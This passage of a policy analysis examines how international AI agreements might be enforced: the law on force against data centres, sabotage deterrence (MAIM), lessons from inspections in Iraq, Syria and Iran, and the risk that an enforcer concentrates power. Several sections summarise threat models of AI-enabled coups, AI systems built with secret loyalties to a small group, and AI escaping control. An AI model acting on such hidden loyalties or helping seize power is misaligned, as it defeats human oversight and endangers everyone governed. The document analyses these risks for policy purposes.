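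The United States and China could seek authorisation for force early, by proposing a UN Security Council resolution when they sign an agreement. The resolution would declare large undeclared training runs a threat to the peace and set out the response. Britain, France and Russia would each have to refrain from vetoing it. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to authorise force against itself, but the resolution could provide a legal basis for enforcing the agreement against every other country.

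### Whether a treaty can license force

Article XII permits action against "a Party or a non-Party". This permission has very little legal force against countries that never joined, because a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. Under its Charter, the UN must make non-members follow the Charter's principles where peace requires it, but nearly every state is now a member, and no AI treaty has comparable authority.

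A state outside the AI agreement that was attacked would keep its full right of self-defence and could ask its allies for help. If it belonged to NATO, the other NATO members would already have promised to assist it, even if some had also signed the AI agreement. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, no AI treaty could excuse a breach of the Charter.

Force between members is easier to defend, because a state can consent to foreign military action on its own territory. But lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts once the government objects. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to act, alone if necessary, to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece, and Turkish troops are still in the north. Article XII forbids permanent occupation, but a state with permission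 to intervene might still stay, as Turkey has.

A joint off switch avoids most of these problems. If the owner has agreed that the chips will stop running without a signature, a key-holder who refuses to sign, in line with the rules, is not using force.

### Choosing a lawful target

A right to use force doesn't make every target lawful. The law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight, would apply from the first attack, regardless of who was in the right. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* examines a case from March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and an attack damaged a third in Bahrain. Banking and food-delivery apps failed, and services in the Emirates were still disrupted ten days later.

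A data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If in doubt, an attacker must treat it as civilian. A site that runs military AI would clearly qualify as a target, but one training a commercial model would qualify only if its military use was almost certain. The fear of losing control of an AI is also a weak basis for an attack under this rule, since the risk that the AI might escape and harm everyone does not contribute to its owner's military action.

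Many sites serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single military target, and don't count damage to the civilian servers inside when judging whether an attack would cause excessive harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count that damage, and would have the attacker use a more precise method, such as hacking, where feasible.

### Who is the aggressor?

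Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond by invoking self-defence. They also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, and that threatening sabotage can be a proportionate response.

Training an AI model is not aggression under current law, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition requires the use of armed force and training involves none. The UN Charter also doesn't allow a state to attack a rival for becoming too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves described MAIM as "preventive sabotage", and virtually all states reject prevention as a justification for sabotage that involves force.

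The argument for force is much stronger morally than legally. A state that knowingly built something that could end its neighbours' independence would seriously wrong them, and it would be strange to blame only the neighbours for resisting. But American companies say they are building AI for science and business. Beijing might see the same data centres as a bid for domination, and no neutral judge could settle the dispute.

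If norms shift as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the law on force could follow, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many more governments accepted self-defence against terrorist groups based abroad. But that change followed the deaths of thousands of people, whereas MAIM depends on governments accepting a new rule before any comparable disaster.

Bethlehem suggests asking whether a state would accept any such rule if an opponent could use it too. A rule that allowed the United States to bomb a Chinese project would also allow China to bomb an American one, and the American projects are currently ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this symmetry, since mutual vulnerability is the point of MAIM, but American officials might not.

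Mazarr, who worked with Rehman on the RAND critique, proposes the opposite rule, in which the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. The promise would add little to the Charter's limits on missile strikes. It would add more to the limits on covert sabotage that falls short of force, where the law is least clear and MAIM is most likely to operate.

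## Learning from arms inspections backed by national force

Governments have tried something like MIRI's hybrid designs to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. International inspectors worked in Iraq, Syria and Iran while the United States and its allies threatened those countries and sometimes bombed them.

### After detection

In a 1961 article called "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that even excellent inspectors will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for RAND.

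*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the responses to a detected violation that Iklé considered. The injured state could restore the military position it would have had without the agreement, much as a state in the basic model of repeated restraint goes back to racing. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent, because the violator gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does. A stronger response would leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. But the injured state would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Iklé doubted that governments would keep this up, because people around the world quickly forget violations and the injured state may have other policies it doesn't want to jeopardise.

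Forty years later, Roberts noticed another weakness of agreements with many members, which is that a breach may threaten only a few of them. East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's weapons, and Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's. This weakness should matter less for superintelligence, but only if governments believe that superintelligence endangers them all.

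The table lists the main attacks in the three cases.

| Attack | Who decided | What inspectors had reported | Inspections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, December 1998 | United States and Britain | Iraq was not cooperating fully | UN weapons inspectors stayed out for almost four years |
| Iraq, March 2003 | United States, Britain and other allies | No banned stockpiles so far, and months of work left | An American-led team searched the occupied country |
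| Syria, April 2017 | United States | Gaps in Syria's declaration, and use of chlorine | Continued, with poor cooperation |
| Syria, April 2018 | United States, Britain and France | Nothing yet on the latest chemical attack | Inspectors reached the scene a week later |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Iran had broken its inspection agreement | Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
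| Iran, February 2026 | United States and Israel | They could not account for Iran's enriched uranium | Iran still kept them out |

The Security Council did not specifically authorise any of these attacks, although the United States and Britain claimed that earlier resolutions covered both attacks on Iraq.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to carry out inspections, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. Trade sanctions would continue until Iraq complied.

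UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents, over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients and 48 long-range missiles. Most of this had survived six weeks of allied bombing. But Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until 1995. It had also secretly destroyed some weapons in 1991 without keeping good records, and later couldn't prove they were gone.

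By 1996 Iraq had no banned weapons left and had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping opponents who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

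American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In the earlier example, a refused search raised the estimated chance of a breach from 47 to 67 per cent, because innocent states refused only four times in ten. If innocent states refuse eight times in ten because they fear for their survival, a refusal raises the estimate only to 50 per cent. Anyone interpreting a refusal therefore has to consider what else the host might be afraid to reveal.

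In December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The inspectors left the next day, and the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes on about 100 targets while the Security Council was still discussing the report. The strikes punished Iraq for obstructing inspections but also ended them. Because the targets included units that guarded Saddam, the strikes gave him another reason to think inspections were a danger to him.

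American intelligence agencies then had to work without inspectors in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies' 2002 conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons was based almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its earlier work so well that the lack of evidence did not surprise analysts.

The threat of invasion got inspectors back into Iraq in November 2002. In less than four months, the UN team made 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and the IAEA found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors found that one type of missile could fly farther than the UN allowed, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of these before the war. The chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, said he needed a few more months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March 2003 and never found the stockpiles they had expected.

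Coe and Vaynman believe that sufficiently intrusive, permanent inspections could have satisfied the United States and prevented the Iraq war. Debs and Monteiro argue that no inspections could have proved the absence of weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman reasonably reply that the team that searched Iraq after the invasion settled the question at modest cost. But it could do so only because Saddam had already lost power. Some American officials also wanted to remove him whatever the inspectors found.

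### Syria from 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The US government blamed the Syrian government and said the attack killed over 1,400. President Obama threatened air strikes, but before he ordered any, the United States and Russia agreed on 14 September to a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously.

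Inspectors came from the convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country on 23 June 2014. An American ship destroyed about 600 tonnes at sea, and facilities abroad finished destroying the rest by January 2016. This is the best result that a threat of force achieved in the three cases. Bombing the stores would have destroyed much less and might have spread poison over nearby towns. Syria's main ally had helped to write the plan, and President Bashar al-Assad could give up the declared weapons without giving up power. An AI agreement would have a similar advantage if it let governments keep the AI they already had, as MIRI's does.

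But Syria's declaration was incomplete, and its forces kept using chemical weapons. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found that they had dropped chlorine on several towns in 2014 and 2015. The convention bans chlorine as a weapon but lets countries keep it for ordinary purposes such as water treatment, so removing the declared stockpile did not remove the means of attack. A country could likewise give up every declared training cluster and later divert chips from its commercial data centres.

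On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later President Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the airbase from which, American officials said, the attack had come. In October the joint investigation also blamed the Syrian government, but Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal and it closed in November. Iklé had expected violators to exploit the weaknesses of international organisations, and Syria's ally on the Security Council did so on its behalf.

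On 14 April 2018, a week after another attack killed about 40 people in Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites, just as OPCW inspectors were arriving in Damascus to investigate. One target was a research centre at Barzah, where the OPCW had reported weeks earlier that its inspectors had seen no breach. The three governments acted on their own intelligence instead. The inspectors concluded in 2019 that the Douma attack had probably involved chlorine, and in 2023 the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force.

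Reported chemical attacks became much rarer after 2018. The strikes may have helped, but Assad was also winning the war by then and had less use for chemical weapons. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government admitted inspectors. The OPCW then estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the old programme, far more than Assad had declared.

In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the Russian veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. An AI inspectorate could have that power from the start, so that no government could end an investigation by vetoing its renewal. But being named had little effect on Syria. In 2021 the members suspended its voting rights in the OPCW, which was a light penalty for killing people with poison gas.

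### Iran, 2025–2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors check its nuclear material. The board mainly faulted Iran for failing to explain nuclear material and past activities at undeclared sites, and did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

On the same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined in on 22 June, striking three nuclear sites. Israel had been preparing its attack for months, so the board's vote probably didn't cause it. Other governments will still notice that the bombing started one day after an adverse finding and the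 declaration of a new site.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. As a result of the attacks, the IAEA also lost track of Iran's uranium. At the time, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent needed for weapons. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, estimated that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it since the bombing.

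Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Britain, France and Germany responded in August by triggering "snapback", a clause in the Security Council resolution that had endorsed Iran's 2015 nuclear deal. The clause would restore the old UN sanctions 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the vote was on keeping the sanctions lifted, a permanent member could use its veto to bring them back but not to block them. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep them lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

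Snapback is the most useful mechanism in the three cases. An AI agreement could make sanctions start automatically after inspectors complained, unless the Council voted to stop them. Neither the United States nor China could then protect itself with a veto. However, Russia and China declared the return of sanctions on Iran invalid, and a great power could ignore sanctions against itself in the same way. The sanctions on Iran also didn't get inspectors back into its bombed sites.

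The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Strikes during this war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum, which Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes as broad agreements in principle to end the war. Grossi expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites soon afterwards. Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, as Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported.

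No final deal followed. Hafezi and Choukeir (2026), in *Iran, US still far apart on deal*, quoted an Iranian official saying so on 3 November, and four days later Euronews reported new US strikes in *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). By mid-November, the only facility inspectors had visited since June 2025 was the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Its inspectors had also noticed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels that probably hold much of the enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

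Each side blames the other for the lack of inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA board in November. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Iran's envoy says in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), an Iranian state report, that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. Iran also worried about leaks, because Washington had offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A government hiding a weapons project would find these arguments convenient, but the fear behind them is reasonable after two wars.

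Trump said on 1 December that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran, according to CGTN's *Trump says US no longer seeking Iran agreement* (2026). Days later he told Fox News that the United States would strike again unless there was a lasting deal, according to Popov's Russian news article *Трамп назвал условие возобновления ударов по Ирану* (2026). If the United States attacks again, it will know less about where to aim than it did in June 2025.

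An attack on an AI project could have the same effect. A surviving copy of the model would fit on a few storage drives, which are far easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium. Inspectors who had been monitoring the model would then have to search for it.

### How much openness a state can afford

Coe and Vaynman explain cases like these with a model of two states, one of which might arm while the other monitors it. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states can't make a deal even though both would gain from one.

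A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a state gains 30 from a secret breach if it gets away with it and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. To deter a breach, inspectors have to catch at least 75 per cent of them, the rate at which the expected gain (0.25 × 30) equals the expected loss (0.75 × 10). Suppose the agreement is worth 16 to the monitoring state. An attack would be worth 4 to it without inspections, and 2 more for every 10 percentage points of detection, because inspectors also learn where the targets are. Once inspectors can catch more than 60 per cent of breaches, an attack is worth more to the monitoring state than the agreement, so the host can't safely allow the 75 per cent that the agreement needs.

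Negotiators could solve this in two ways. If inspections revealed half as much about targets, an attack would never be worth more than 14, and the host could safely accept any level of inspection. Or if the penalty for getting caught were 30 instead of 10, inspectors would need to catch only half of all breaches, and the host could accept that level of inspection. Iklé's tougher penalties can therefore make lighter inspections enough, as long as the penalty isn't the attack that the host fears.

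The United States and the Soviet Union took the first approach in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans initially proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept these at their own factories. They later designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The guarantee processors that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose for AI chips would do a similar job.

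States can also limit things that they can monitor without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian to military planes and governments did not want inspectors to discover how weak their defences were. Very large data centres, like warships, are slow to build and easy to count, but the work inside them, like aircraft production, can switch quickly from civilian to military purposes. The United States and China could therefore probably agree to limit the number of large data centres well before they agreed to inspections of what the chips were doing.

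A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the problem by reporting only whether the host was complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the inspectors to report cheating and to keep everything else from the host's enemies. UNSCOM did not meet the second condition. MIRI's November agreement would not try to meet it, since Washington and Beijing would each receive unfiltered reports containing the kind of information that Saddam feared inspectors would give the United States. The September treaty's confidentiality rules would be safer for the host, provided spies did not join the inspection teams.

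### What transfers to AI

The threat of force got inspectors into Iraq in 2002 and chemical weapons out of Syria in 2013. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the threat of sabotage could lead a state to accept inspections. But the threat works only if the state believes that cooperating will keep it safe. Iraq let inspectors in and was invaded anyway, and Iran declared its Isfahan plant the day before the bombing began. A government with a secret AI project might conclude that disclosing it would only help an attacker.

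An AI treaty could reduce this fear by forbidding attacks on a newly declared site until inspectors had visited it. Even a 48-hour wait, like the one suggested earlier for MIRI's drafts, might have let inspectors see the Isfahan plant. The rule should have a short deadline so that a state could not use a late declaration to finish a dangerous training run. It would also have to cover findings of past breaches, because a government that expects an air strike after an adverse vote has strong reason to expel the inspectors first.

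Inspectors' findings could also become less reliable if those findings might start a war. An official might soften a report to prevent an attack or exaggerate it to encourage one. An agency can limit this by publishing its measurements separately from its judgement about whether they amount to a breach, and by leaving the response to somebody else. Blix's team reported what it had found and what it still couldn't account for, and its reports proved much more accurate than the intelligence that governments used to justify the invasion of Iraq.

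Iraq, Syria and Iran were not great powers. They had no nuclear weapons and could not damage the United States as badly as it could damage them. Even Russia's protection of Syria made the Americans more careful, and they warned Russian forces before the 2017 strike. These cases are therefore reasonable evidence about how the United States and China might together treat a smaller country, but poor evidence about how they would treat each other. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly calls the analogy between AI and arms control "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers methods for checking a site without revealing too much to inspectors, but it can't give two rivals a shared interest in restraint.

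The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, one of four cases of non-compliance in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), a study published by NIPP, is a better guide to a breach by a great power. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, while it was still being built. Its location broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed such early-warning radars only at the edge of a country. American officials complained for years and said that the violation stood in the way of further agreements, but the United States did not bomb the radar. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it. Patience worked because an unfinished radar posed little immediate danger, whereas a superintelligence project discovered at a similar stage might be finished in far less than six years.

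## Limiting the power of whoever enforces

Strong states enforced limits on Iraq, Syria and Iran. An international body strong enough to do the same to the United States or China could also dominate every other country. A weaker body would be safer, but it could enforce limits only on weak countries.

### How strong an enforcer can safely be

A rough model shows when an enforcer could be both effective and safe. Suppose the members of an agreement have a combined strength of 100, and the stronger side wins any confrontation. The strongest member has a strength of s, and the international body has its own forces with a strength of B. The body can coerce every member only if B > s. But if the strongest member captured the body, the other members could stop the two of them only if

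B + s < 100 − s.

Both conditions can hold only if s is less than a third of the total.

| Strongest member | The body needs more than | The body must have less than | Is there a safe range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | Yes |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | Yes, but a narrow one |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | No |

If the body borrowed its members' forces instead, nobody would have to fear a new army, and the other members could still outmatch the strongest one as long as s was below 50. But this would require nearly all of them to take part. If s is 40 and a member with a strength of 25 stays out, the rest have only 35 against the strongest member's 40.

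Neither arrangement would work if strength meant computing power, because the United States has well over half of it. Military strength is more evenly spread, but nuclear weapons would still protect the United States and China from any enforcer, whether legitimate or tyrannical. Most other countries have no such protection, yet the United States has rejected centralised control of AI most firmly.

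### The old argument about a world state

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, despite the danger of war, to a single power that absorbed the rest. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Scholars disagree about what this objection covers. According to *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, Pauline Kleingeld thinks Kant opposed only a world state created by violence. *International Right and Kant’s World-Federation* argues that Kant was not ultimately committed to a coercive world state, because he had an alternative in a federation. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant's objection would apply to a consortium that forced countries to join, but not to one they joined freely.

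Kant's prediction of collapse is less reassuring if AI can do the work of governing. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* warns that someone with privileged access to the AI used in administration, policing and information systems could overwhelm the usual checks on political power. A despot who no longer needed millions of distant officials might keep control of a very large territory.

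The economist Bryan Caplan explained on Econlib (2005) why a world government could make tyranny last. Totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when leaders die, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao. A regime could prevent this by shielding future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind freer rivals. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan also worried about any technology that helped solve the succession problem, and an AI that kept carrying out a dead ruler's wishes would surely be one.

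On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. In the book chapter he was quoting, "The Totalitarian Threat", the estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one is left. These are guesses, but they show how much importance he gives to having countries outside a single government's control. He also thought AI was a minor danger, so he had little to weigh against the risk of tyranny.

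The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for strong global governance. He argues that some future technology might destroy civilisation unless every state refrains from misusing it. States have failed to remove the danger of nuclear war after decades of trying, and Bostrom doubts that they could build effective institutions quickly once a worse danger became obvious. He argues only for the power to prevent catastrophes, which is much narrower than the power of a general world government. He also concedes that a world government captured by a bad ideology could permanently end political progress, and he does not say which risk is greater.

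The disagreement depends on how much an enforcer would reduce the risk of human extinction and how much it would raise the risk of lasting tyranny. Suppose it would cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, and somebody considers lasting tyranny half as bad as extinction. For that person, the enforcer is worth having if it raises the chance of lasting tyranny by less than 10 percentage points. A full world government would fail this test on Caplan's figures, which imply an increase of at least 20 points. A body that only limited AI could easily pass, provided its powers stayed that narrow.

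In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney rejects both a world state and unrestrained rivalry, arguing that people are in danger when nobody restrains a ruler and also when nobody restrains states. He proposes mutual restraint, in which members bind one another but no one controls all the force. One of his examples is the United States before its Civil War, when the central government had a small army and the states kept their own militias. That arrangement lasted about 70 years and ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Members strong enough to resist tyranny can also resist a law they dislike, as the slave states did.

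Hybrid designs such as MIRI's are the closest AI equivalent, because member states keep the weapons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* raises the question of whether such decentralised governance can provide global security without a coercive authority. An AI limit would be hardest to enforce against a member whose forces the others rely on.

### How an enforcer could go wrong

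A powerful member could capture the body without breaking any rule. Under MIRI's November agreement, the United States and China would fund the regular budget and could appoint and recall the Director-General, who heads the technical staff. A Director-General who wanted a second four-year term would have an incentive to avoid displeasing either country.

A group inside the body could also take control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Coups usually need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Plotters with AI systems that obeyed them would no longer need that cooperation.

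An enforcement body would be especially dangerous if it also built the most advanced AI. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed, and the AI might soon be able to run the economy and disarm other countries. The board could choose to give the power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its own government could take it over. A consortium of governments would face fewer checks. It could combine its members' armed forces and control the whole chip supply chain, and it would have fewer adversaries. The same features would make it good at enforcing a ban.

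The body's mandate could widen for sensible technical reasons. MIRI's November agreement does not say whether the Director-General may reissue an emergency change to the limits after it expires at 30 days. The mandate is more likely to grow slowly, as better training methods require the body to monitor ever smaller clusters.

The number of people under scrutiny could grow in the same way. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Around a million work at the most important hardware companies, and several million or more have basic technical knowledge of AI. An agency that began by interviewing the 5,000 researchers would have a safety argument for adding each larger group.

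At the extreme, Bostrom imagined a system that watched everybody all the time through wearable cameras and microphones, which he thought could cost about $140 per person per year. He had in mind technologies that would let any individual destroy a city. No proposed AI treaty includes anything like it, but pressure for closer surveillance would grow if people could train dangerous AI at home. A government could also use files on researchers and their movements to silence critics.

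People could not escape a world government by moving abroad, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out. It adds that voters already know too little about their national governments. Elections might also do little to restrain such a government. Qureshi describes the view of Hadshar, who works at Forethought, that elections, laws and strikes could continue formally but lose their effect once leaders no longer needed human workers. A body that only limited AI would leave countries free to differ in almost everything else. People could still move to a country whose other laws they preferred, though an AI researcher who wanted to do forbidden work would have nowhere to go.

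### MIRI's reply to the charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, because people could misuse its controls on chips, training and researchers. They argue that racing creates more risk. They expect a private company, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving between one and ten people in control. A halt, they argue, would give governments time to set up better institutions first. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

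This reply is strongest if somebody can build a superintelligence and control it. But Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn to control one in time. If they are right, a race is more likely to end in extinction than in dictatorship. The risk of extinction is still a good reason to prefer their agreement, but fear of tyranny then adds less to the case against racing than they suggest. Forethought also argues that a government would probably step in, which makes it less likely that a handful of company executives would end up ruling, though that government's leaders could hold the power instead.

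Ending the halt might also create the danger it was meant to postpone. Scher and colleagues list the creation of a cautious, globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, and the council that had enforced the ban would be well placed to run it. World leaders could also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power before they ended the halt. Both are serious problems, but neither has an obvious point at which everyone would agree it was solved, so a government that benefited from the restrictions could always find a reason to keep them.

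### Who holds power under mutual sabotage

Mutual sabotage deterrence creates no new institution for anyone to capture, and it leaves rival states in place. On Caplan's argument, that makes a permanent world tyranny much less likely. But this advantage lasts only while the rivals stay roughly balanced. A state that crippled every other project and finished its own could end up with no rivals.

Even a stable standoff would give a few governments power over everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues describe deterrence among "AI superpowers", which have the spies, hackers and missiles to make their threats credible. Indonesia or Nigeria would share the danger of a superintelligence that escaped control, but would have no vote on where to draw the red line and little ability to strike. A small country that started a forbidden project could expect sabotage, while the superpowers might hesitate to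 attack each other for the same thing.

The wider strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues would also keep advanced chips from "rogue actors", a term they apply to terrorist groups and small pariah states. No neutral body would decide which states were pariahs. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend partly on how many chips it has, so a country labeled a pariah could lose much more than access to weapons.

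MAIM would also let the leaders keep most of the advantage they already have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that leading countries or companies could make a temporary lead permanent, for example by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping international regulation. If Washington and Beijing alone drew the red lines, they could allow the AI they already had and forbid others to develop the means of overtaking them. The paper also points out that a cyberattack on an AI-run military could give the attacker control of it. A state might therefore use access it had prepared for sabotage to take over a rival's forces.

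Threats of sabotage also would not protect people from their own governments. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how a tiny number of people could choose the goals of AI used throughout an economy, government and military. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A rival that did not feel threatened would have no reason to sabotage such a system. Fear of sabotage could even help a would-be dictator, because a government that moved its AI work to secret military sites for protection would also hide it from courts, journalists and legislators.

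Barnett and Scher rate the danger of authoritarian rule as equal under mutual threats of sabotage (MAIM) and under a coordinated halt, which seems fair. The worst outcome is more extreme with a central body, since whoever captured it might rule everyone. Domination by two or three states is more likely under MAIM, though smaller countries could still play them off against each other, as many did during the Cold War.

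### Safeguards and their weaknesses

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | How it can fail | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Using AI rules to control other things | Better training methods give officials reasons to widen it | Disputes over what it covers take time |
| Split keys | One person or state shutting down everyone's chips | Key-holders collude, or one holds the others to ransom | Each extra signature adds delay |
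| Vetoes | Action against a veto-holder | Veto-holders act together against everybody else | One refusal can stop it |
| Rotating staff | Officials building a personal following | Staff stay loyal to the governments that sent them | New staff need time to learn |
| Courts | Punishment without good evidence | Judges can't see secret evidence, and strong states ignore them | Hearings can take months |
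| Sunset clauses | Emergency powers becoming permanent | The people in power renew them or ignore the date | Powers may lapse during a crisis |
| Right to leave | Trapping members under a bad regime | Cheats can leave too | A departing state gains time to prepare |

A narrow mandate would work better if members had to approve any extension to a new kind of research, while the limits on training fell automatically under a formula agreed in advance. The body could then keep up with better training methods without gaining general discretion. Officials might still manipulate the measurements used in the formula, but outside experts could check those more easily than a claim about an emergency.

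Each additional veto makes it more likely that a justified action will be blocked. If each veto-holder approved such an action 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two would both approve it 81 per cent of the time, and five would all approve it only 59 per cent of the time. Vetoes can also keep a restriction in place after it has stopped being useful. Scher and colleagues see the American and Chinese vetoes in their agreement as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the limits, but either country could use its veto to stop the other from catching up in a field that had become safe.

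That agreement already provides for rotation by limiting a Director-General to eight years. But if AI systems do most of the inspecting, replacing the people at the top will achieve little unless their successors can check what the systems are programmed to do. Similarly, splitting the keys to the world's chips does not control an AI that the body already runs on its own computers.

Courts struggle most with disputes that depend on secret evidence or involve great powers, the two kinds that matter here. Scher and colleagues note that intelligence-sharing arrangements commonly forbid passing information to third parties, potentially even oversight bodies, without the supplying agency's permission. A judge might therefore never see the satellite images behind an accusation. After the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in the Nicaragua case, the United States vetoed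 a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

Forethought recommends a sunset clause for any international AGI project, requiring members to renegotiate its governance after a fixed number of years. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim rules in 1964. The United States initially held about 61 per cent of the votes, and permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 per cent. This precedent is encouraging because the dominant member accepted less power, but Intelsat's satellites could not help the United States resist its partners. If an AGI project had already given its leaders a decisive advantage, the renegotiation would depend on their goodwill.

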